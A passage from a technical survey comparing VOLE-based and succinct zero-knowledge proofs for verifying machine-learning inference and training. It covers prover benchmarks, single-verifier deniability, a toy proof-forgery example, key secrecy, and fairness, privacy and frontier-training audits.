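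A faster processor alone would not close the gap, because sending the VOLE-based proof at the test's 500 Mbit/s takes longer than zkGPT's total time. Even if the prover's arithmetic took no time, it would need a connection of more than 800 Mbit/s to beat zkGPT. If the proof's 2.24 GB includes the commitments to the weights, later answers to the same verifier would require sending about 1.3 GB, which takes 21 seconds, roughly the same as zkGPT.

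LogVOLE would remove nearly all of this traffic, but the estimated 22 seconds for its commitments is already as long as zkGPT's whole proof.

Part of zkGPT's speed comes from using its processor cores better. Older systems based on sum-check go through a network layer by layer, and their threads wait for one another at each layer. Qu and colleagues put the rounded result of every step into the prover's committed input, so the checks on different layers no longer depend on one another and the prover can run them in parallel.

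The comparison between the two kinds of system is less clear on single operations. *OpenLLM*, by Yang, Ren and colleagues, reports smaller proofs and verification that takes less computation, but claims only "competitive efficiency" against the best interactive protocols, a group that includes most VOLE-based systems. That wording suggests that the interactive provers were still about as fast on some of the operations tested.

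### Larger language models

In 2024 and 2025, succinct proofs for models with billions of weights were still very slow. *DiFR* (2025), which compares ways of verifying inference, reports that *ZKTorch* took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. It also reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B. According to Wang, zkLLM ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

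*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs of a 2,000-token answer. This is too pessimistic because it reaches both figures by multiplying by 2,000. A prover needs to commit to the weights only once, and one forward pass over the finished text can cover all its tokens. FlashProve proves whole requests this way, after the model has answered them.

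Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes zk-SNARKs as "uniquely fit for provable inference". Its prover, FlashProve, handles about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 graphics processor with 24 processor cores. Infobae reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve would take. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for another model but has not published its code.

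The 110 tokens per second depend on batching. Razzaq lists 111 tokens per second for 24 simultaneous requests, so if each has the full 1,024 tokens, all 24 proofs are ready after about 3.7 minutes. A single request runs at only 17 tokens per second and takes about a minute at that length. The prover is also fast because Maverick is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. The prover's work grows with the 17 billion weights in use rather than all 400 billion.

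FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, but Ticong notes that this ratio compares proving with prompt processing. Generating an answer one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio should be lower for a long answer. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but the researchers found no measurable slowdown when they checked every token of the reply.

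Infobae reports that FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic warns that proving time could leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address.

Lu and colleagues' system proved 32 tokens of GPT-2 in 112.3 seconds, or about 0.28 tokens per second. FlashProve's rate is nearly 400 times higher, for a model with about 145 times as many active weights. Much of this difference comes from hardware, because the VOLE-based systems were all timed on CPUs. Hashing and Fourier transforms run very well on graphics processors, and a VOLE-based prover might also run much faster on one.

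A graphics processor would not reduce the traffic, however. Lu and colleagues' proof sends about 40 MB per token of GPT-2, not counting the weights. A 1,024-token request would take more than 40 GB, compared with 18.78 MB for FlashProve on a far larger model. LogVOLE could shrink those messages too, but the prover would still have to commit to more than five billion values, which would take nearly seven minutes on 16 cores.

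### Where VOLE-based proofs still lead

The table lists the main results by the year of the test. Only rows from the same test allow a fair comparison of times.

| Year | System | What it proved | Hardware | Prover time | Proof or traffic | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Spartan | 1,024 × 1,024 matrix product | More than 600 GB of memory | At least 5,000 s (extrapolated) | At most 100 KB | Virgo, QuickSilver |
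| 2021 | Virgo | Same product | 148 GB of memory | 357 s | 221 KB | Spartan, QuickSilver |
| 2021 | QuickSilver (VOLE) | Same product | One thread, 1 GB of memory | 10 s | 25.2 MB | Spartan, Virgo |
| 2024 | zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, one forward pass | A100 | 803 s | – | None |
| 2025 | ZKML | GPT-2 | 32 threads | About 4,100 s | – | Lu and colleagues, zkGPT |
| 2025 | Lu and colleagues (VOLE) | GPT-2 | 32 threads, 500 Mbit/s | 112 s | 2.24 GB | ZKML, zkGPT |
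| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 threads | About 22 s | 101 KB | ZKML, Lu and colleagues |
| 2026 | NanoZK | One layer, 128 numbers per token | One processor, 64 GB of memory | 94 s | 5.7 KB | None |
| 2026 | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | H100, 24 cores, 290 GB of memory | 59 s alone, 9 s each in a batch of 24 | 18.78 MB | VerInf |

NanoZK's row covers a single small layer because Wang measured complete layers only up to that size. For GPT-2, which uses 768 numbers per token, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU. All 12 layers would take about 14 minutes in sequence, or about 2 minutes on 12 GPUs. The projected proof totals about 83 KB.

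The clearest remaining advantage of VOLE-based proofs is that the prover needs less memory. Wang's prover handles one layer at a time, which divides its memory use by the number of layers, but a single layer with 256 numbers per token still needed more than 64 GB. FlashProve reads the weights into its graphics processor in segments but needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory to hold them. A model owner with modest hardware and a fast connection to one verifier may be able to run only a VOLE-based proof.

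VOLE-based systems also still look fast on image classifiers. Lu and colleagues' speedup over Mystique implies that they proved ResNet-101 in seconds. Chen and colleagues' succinct argument took well over an hour for the smaller ResNet-50, and zkCNN took up to two minutes for VGG16. Nobody ran these systems on the same machine with the same images, and zkGPT's methods might well close the gap for classifiers as they did for GPT-2.

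VOLE-based provers also have an advantage in computations with no large matrix products, where Thaler's technique doesn't help. One example is SHA-256, a standard hash function that a provider might use to tie a proof to a published hash of the weights. Wang keeps SHA-256 out of the proof because it would add about 25,000 constraints per hash, which would take on the order of a second at the row rate above. SHA-256 needs a similar number of AND gates, which QuickSilver would prove in about 3 milliseconds on one thread, sending about 3 KB.

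## What an audit loses when only one party can check the proof

A model owner who chooses a VOLE-based proof for its low memory use can convince only one verifier at a time, but an auditor usually checks a model so that customers, a regulator or the public can rely on the result. *SoK*, a survey of VOLE-based protocols, lists the single-verifier limit as a drawback, because the verifier checks the proof using a private state that must stay secret. Anyone who holds that state, which includes Δ and the keys, can forge an entire proof, even of a false claim, just as they could forge a single opening in the earlier toy example.

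### How a verifier can forge a proof

Take the claim that some whole number, when squared, leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 101. No such number exists. A real prover would commit to the number and to its square, pass QuickSilver's check and open the square as 2. A verifier with Δ = 7 can produce the entire record alone:

1. It makes up the keys that it would have received during setup, say 30 for the number, 60 for the square and 11 for the mask.
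2. It writes down two random correction values, 45 and 83, as if a prover had sent them. The keys become 30 + 7·45 = 345, or 42, and 60 + 7·83 = 641, or 35.
3. It picks a challenge, 10, and computes its own side of the check. The gate gives 42·42 − 35·7 = 1,519, or 4, and the masked total W is 10·4 + 11 = 51.
4. The prover's answer consists of two numbers, U and V, with U + V·Δ = W. The verifier picks V = 20 at random and solves U = W − V·Δ = 51 − 140, which is 12.
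5. To open the square as 2, it writes down m = 35 − 7·2 = 21.

Every check passes, since 12 + 20·7 = 152, or 51, and 21 + 7·2 = 35.

This is the simulator that Yang and colleagues use to prove that QuickSilver is zero-knowledge. Because its output has exactly the same distribution as a real conversation, an outsider can't tell the two apart, even with the verifier's full records. (Publicly verifiable proofs escape this problem because their simulators rely on a power that no real party has, such as choosing what the hash function outputs.)

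A signature from the owner doesn't solve the problem, because it would show that the owner sent 45, 83, 12, 20 and 21 but not that the verifier's keys were 30, 60 and 11. A verifier who wanted to cover for a dishonest owner could pick a Δ and work out keys that make the signed numbers pass the check.

The verifier can also change one key and report that an honest proof failed, and the owner can't show otherwise. This rules out some useful contracts. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes an earlier design in which a provider and a customer both deposit money, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. With a VOLE-based proof, whoever held the deposits could not tell whether the proof had passed.

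### What the model owner gains

The same property, which cryptographers call deniability, protects the owner. Suppose the owner proves to an auditor that its unreleased model fails 10% of a safety test. The auditor can tell a journalist the result, but can't hand over a file that proves it. A thief who copies the auditor's records gets no proof either.

Some designers add deniability on purpose. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) describes how to add it to zk-SNARKs, which would otherwise convince anyone. The holder of a digital credential proves that either the issuer signed the credential or someone signed the current challenge with the verifier's secret key. The verifier knows that it didn't sign the challenge, so it believes the credential is real. Anyone else may suspect that the verifier helped make the proof. The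 addition takes only 4,219 constraints.

Deniability covers only the proof. The auditor can still testify, and emails, contracts and signed reports remain as evidence. An owner who publishes a hash of its weights also leaves a permanent record that it committed to some model on a certain date.

### Five audiences

The table compares five groups that might want to rely on a proof of inference.

| Who needs convincing | Who holds Δ | Must both sides be online? | Price of a second verifier | What people must still trust |
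|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | The customer | For setup, after which the proof can be one message | New commitments to all the weights and a new proof | The customer's own computer |
| Client of a hired auditor | The auditor | For setup, as above | Another complete audit | The auditor's honesty and care with Δ |
| Regulator | The regulator, or several agencies in shares | No, if it publishes LogVOLE parameters | Another proof, or a multi-verifier proof for a group | The regulator's staff, or enough members of the group |
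| Court | An expert with a new Δ | Yes, and the owner must cooperate during the dispute | One session per expert | The expert, and earlier records of the model and the answer |
| Public | Nobody | No | One more download | The hash function and the published commitment |

A customer who holds Δ doesn't need to trust an auditor, but has to do the verifier's work, which took about half a minute per GPT-2 answer in Qu and colleagues' test. Few customers of a large model would accept this for every question. The provider also has to commit to the weights again for each customer.

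A hired auditor verifies the proof once and can sign a statement that names the model's hash, the test and the result. Signing takes almost no computation, but readers have to believe the auditor. In most audits, a second firm could inspect the first firm's files, but here the files prove nothing, so an auditor who colludes with the owner leaves no evidence in them. This is a serious weakness if the owner also pays the auditor.

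Escudero and colleagues describe DECO, a product that already relies on an intermediary to check proofs. It lets people prove facts about private data, such as a bank balance, to an oracle, which is an independent node that checks outside information for a blockchain. DECO uses VOLE-based proofs because its circuits have tens of billions of gates, and it proves to only one oracle at a time. Everyone else on the blockchain depends on what that oracle reports.

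A regulator checks the same models repeatedly, so it benefits most from keeping its keys for the weights from one proof to the next. It can also require a model's owner to repeat a proof for another agency.

A dispute may reach a court long after the session ended, and the old transcript is useless as evidence. An expert can choose a new Δ and ask the owner to prove the disputed answer again. This works only if the owner still has the weights and published a hash of them before the dispute, since otherwise the owner could substitute a model that gives better answers. The court also needs a reliable record of the question and the answer, so both sides should sign them at the time of the query.

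No one can hold Δ on behalf of the public, so the public has to rely on an auditor's signature unless the owner produces a publicly verifiable proof. The owner can do this with a succinct argument or with VOLE-in-the-head, which Baum and colleagues designed for this purpose.

### Audits of training

VOLE-based audits already exist as research prototypes. The earliest of the three main examples, *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023), certifies that a decision tree is fair. A decision tree classifies people through a series of tests, such as whether their income exceeds some amount. Xing and colleagues report that the proof protocol in *Confidential-PROFITT* derives from VOLE.

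The owner commits to the tree and its training data, and proves that the tree is a valid and fair result for that data, without proving each training step. Fairness here can mean demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable decision, or equalized odds, which makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome. Certification took less than two minutes on four standard datasets about crime, credit and income. *Confidential-PROFITT* presents certification as an alternative to testing a finished model, where the result can depend heavily on the chosen test cases.

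According to Luck and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that the owner commits to its real training data, because an owner who can invent the data can also make a decision tree look fair.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) audits privacy. In differentially private training, the owner limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. A number called ε measures how much the model can still reveal about one person, so lower is better. Outsiders can't confirm a claimed ε by querying the model, because attacks on it can only establish a minimum leak. One such audit measured an ε of 1.6 for a model whose theoretical limit was 8.

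Their proofs use VOLE correlations and build on QuickSilver, with the auditor generating Δ. An owner who chose the noise could pick convenient values, and an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it, so both contribute to the seed that generates it. The owner commits to a random number, and the auditor replies with another and signs a hash of the commitment and the reply. The two numbers combined form the seed for all the noise. Neither side can control the seed, and only the owner knows it. The owner then proves that it used this seed throughout the training.

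For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, certified training reached these results:

| Running time | Test accuracy | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |

The full run had 225 training steps, at about 27 minutes per step. The model was very simple, a logistic regression on image features from a network that others had trained on public data. Proving the training of the whole network would take far longer.

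A second auditor would need about another 100 hours. It would also have to trust the first auditor's signature on the seed, because the owner and the first auditor could have chosen the noise together. If it didn't trust the signature, the owner would have to train a new model with a new seed. Brave, the browser company where some of the researchers work, describes the framework as a way to convince users, customers, regulators or governments. Each would need a separate session or have to trust someone who had one.

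Luck and colleagues add that the privacy guarantee assumes each person's data appears only once, which the proof doesn't check. More recently, *ZKBoost* (2026) applied VOLE-based proofs to training XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees.

### Showing every verifier the same model

A model owner could commit to a careful model with the regulator and a cheaper one with a customer. The regulator and the customer can't detect this by comparing their keys, because each has its own Δ and its own random numbers.

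The usual remedy is for the model owner to publish a single commitment to the weights, as in Mystique. The commitment can be a hash of the weights, but the hash should include a secret random number, because otherwise anyone with a leaked copy of the weights could confirm that it was genuine.

With an ordinary hash function, proving to a verifier that the weights match the hash can take longer than proving the inference. SHA-256 takes about 25,000 AND gates for every 64 bytes, so GPT-2's 117 million weights at 16 bits each need about 91 billion gates. At QuickSilver's single-thread speed, proving those gates takes about 3.3 hours and 11 GB of traffic for each verifier, while the GPT-2 inference proof takes less than two minutes. The owner does this only once per verifier, as long as the verifier keeps its keys. Hash functions designed for proofs need fewer gates, but linking them to VOLE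 commitments still takes work, as the fairness audit below shows.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications*, address the problem at the step where the parties create the correlations. Their protocol lets an owner who has committed to a vector generate VOLE correlations for that same vector with several parties, so the owner doesn't need to prove a hash inside the circuit separately for each verifier.

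### Checking the model that customers use

A public hash also lets an auditor and a customer refer to the same model. In the procedure Luck and colleagues describe, the owner publishes a commitment to its model, the auditor checks the model and may sign the commitment, and the owner then proves to each customer that its answers come from the committed model.

An owner who sees the test data before committing to a model can build one that passes the test and behaves badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues therefore have the owner commit first. The auditor then draws fresh test data, and the owner proves the model's result on that data. Luck and colleagues prove that the chance of a bad model passing is at most the proof's own error plus the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

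In practice, an audit is more likely to give a wrong result because of its test sample than because of the cryptography. Suppose the auditor requires 95% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 90%. With 100 fresh cases, the model passes by luck about 6% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the probability falls below one in ten million but is still far higher than a soundness error of 2^−40. The owner also sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely use them again. A second verifier who wants to run its own test needs new data as well as a new proof.

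Even a fair test before release says nothing about the answers that customers later receive unless someone checks those too. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, avoid proving every answer to every customer. Their system checks that a classifier treats two groups similarly, for example in approving loans. It uses Wolverine's protocol and works in three phases:

1. The owner commits to its model and proves to the auditor that the gap between the groups is below an agreed limit on a set of calibration data.
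2. Each customer sends a signed query and receives a signed answer. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of both, which reveals neither.
3. Later, the owner commits to all the queries and answers and proves that the gap is also below the limit on these. The parties then pick random records from each group. For each one, the owner proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

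The signatures let the auditor find out who was at fault if a record doesn't match. They would also give a court the record it needs of the question and answer.

To change the measured gap by one percentage point, the owner has to falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one of the groups. Franzese and colleagues check 3,800 records from each group. The probability that this sample contains no falsified record is at most 0.995^3,800, or about five in a billion. For a change of a quarter of a percentage point, the probability is under 1%.

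On a laptop, the first phase took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the dataset. Answering a customer took about 0.23 seconds, and the final audit of a logistic regression took about 83 minutes. Most of the audit time went into checking the 7,600 records against the customers' hashes, which took about two-thirds of a second per record even though each record holds only a few dozen numbers.

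For larger networks, Franzese and colleagues estimated the time from Mystique's speed, which they put at 535 seconds per ResNet-101 inference. By their estimate, the owner's and auditor's work averages 9.7 seconds per query over a million customer queries, or about 112 days in total. Lu and colleagues' 41-fold speedup over Mystique would reduce that to about three days, which is reasonable for a yearly audit.

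The customers never check a proof in this system, so they have to trust the auditor. Franzese and colleagues assume that the owner, the auditor and the customers don't collude and that the owner can't invent customers. The owner commits to its model only with the auditor, and the hashes cover only queries and answers, so a second auditor would need a new commitment to the model. It could still use the same customer hashes, so the owner couldn't show it a model that gave different answers to many of the sampled queries.

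Publicly verifiable alternatives exist for small models. *FairProof* (2024) gives customers certificates that anyone can check and ensures that every customer gets the same model. Franzese and colleagues report that each query takes about four minutes of a customer's time for a network with 130 parameters. *FairProof* checks a different property, whether the model treats similar people similarly, so this figure is only a rough guide to how long public proofs take. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* lets anyone check the kind of proof that *Confidential-PROFITT* gives to one auditor. *FairZK* (2025) compares its method with a version of OATH rebuilt on a zk-SNARK and reports that its own is 96 to 161 times as fast for logistic regression. Neither *FairZK* nor the rebuilt OATH uses VOLE, so the result doesn't show whether VOLE-based or publicly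 verifiable proofs are faster.

### Keeping Δ secret

An owner could bribe an employee of the auditor or break into its computers to learn Δ during an audit, then forge a proof that the auditor would accept. If the owner steals Δ after the audit ends, the result still stands because the owner's messages can no longer change, but the auditor can't safely reuse its keys to check another answer. The owner's weights stay hidden in either case, since Δ and the keys reveal nothing about them.

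The verifier can also reveal Δ by accident. In the QuickSilver example with the mask, the prover sent 3 and 29, and the verifier's total was 4. If the verifier included that total in an error report, the prover could solve 3 + 29·Δ = 4 and get Δ = 7. A verifier should therefore reply only "accept" or "reject" and keep its logs private.

The prover learns something about Δ even from a bare rejection, because it rules out the values of Δ, at most two, for which the proof would have passed. The prover who claimed that 3·5 = 16 would have learned from a rejection that Δ was neither 7 nor 20. In the toy field, 50 rejected proofs could rule out 100 of the 101 keys, leaving only the correct one. In the 61-bit field, a million rejections rule out at most two million keys, less than a trillionth of the total.

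Honest proofs always pass, so a rejection means someone cheated or something broke. The verifier can stop after the first rejection and choose a new Δ. The owner then has to commit to the weights again and repeat the proof that they match the public hash. This extra work also discourages verifiers from changing Δ as a routine precaution. A group can instead split Δ in a multi-verifier proof, so that a thief would have to steal every share, but its members have to coordinate, and enough of them have to be honest.

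### What an international agreement would need

Governments face the hardest version of these problems, because they may not trust each other's auditors. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify the training of the largest models. Current rules, such as the EU AI Act's extra obligations for models trained with more than about 10^25 computing operations, depend on what developers report about themselves.

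Their design has several parts that any such audit would need. The developer publishes hashes of its data, initial weights and architecture before training starts, and hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor signs the final record before anyone reveals the random seed that selects which steps to check, so the developer can't adjust the record to suit the test. An independent device records the traffic between the developer's machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The customers' hashes in OATH serve the same purpose.

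The proposal uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine instead of VOLE. The virtual machine proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proposal would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. They list thirteen unsolved problems.

A VOLE-based verifier could use the same hashes, signatures and random checks. But each country would need its own Δ and its own proof, or a share of a group's Δ. A country that joined later couldn't check earlier proofs, so the developer would have to redo them. That would require the old weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that saving them for just 100 training steps of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 81 TB.
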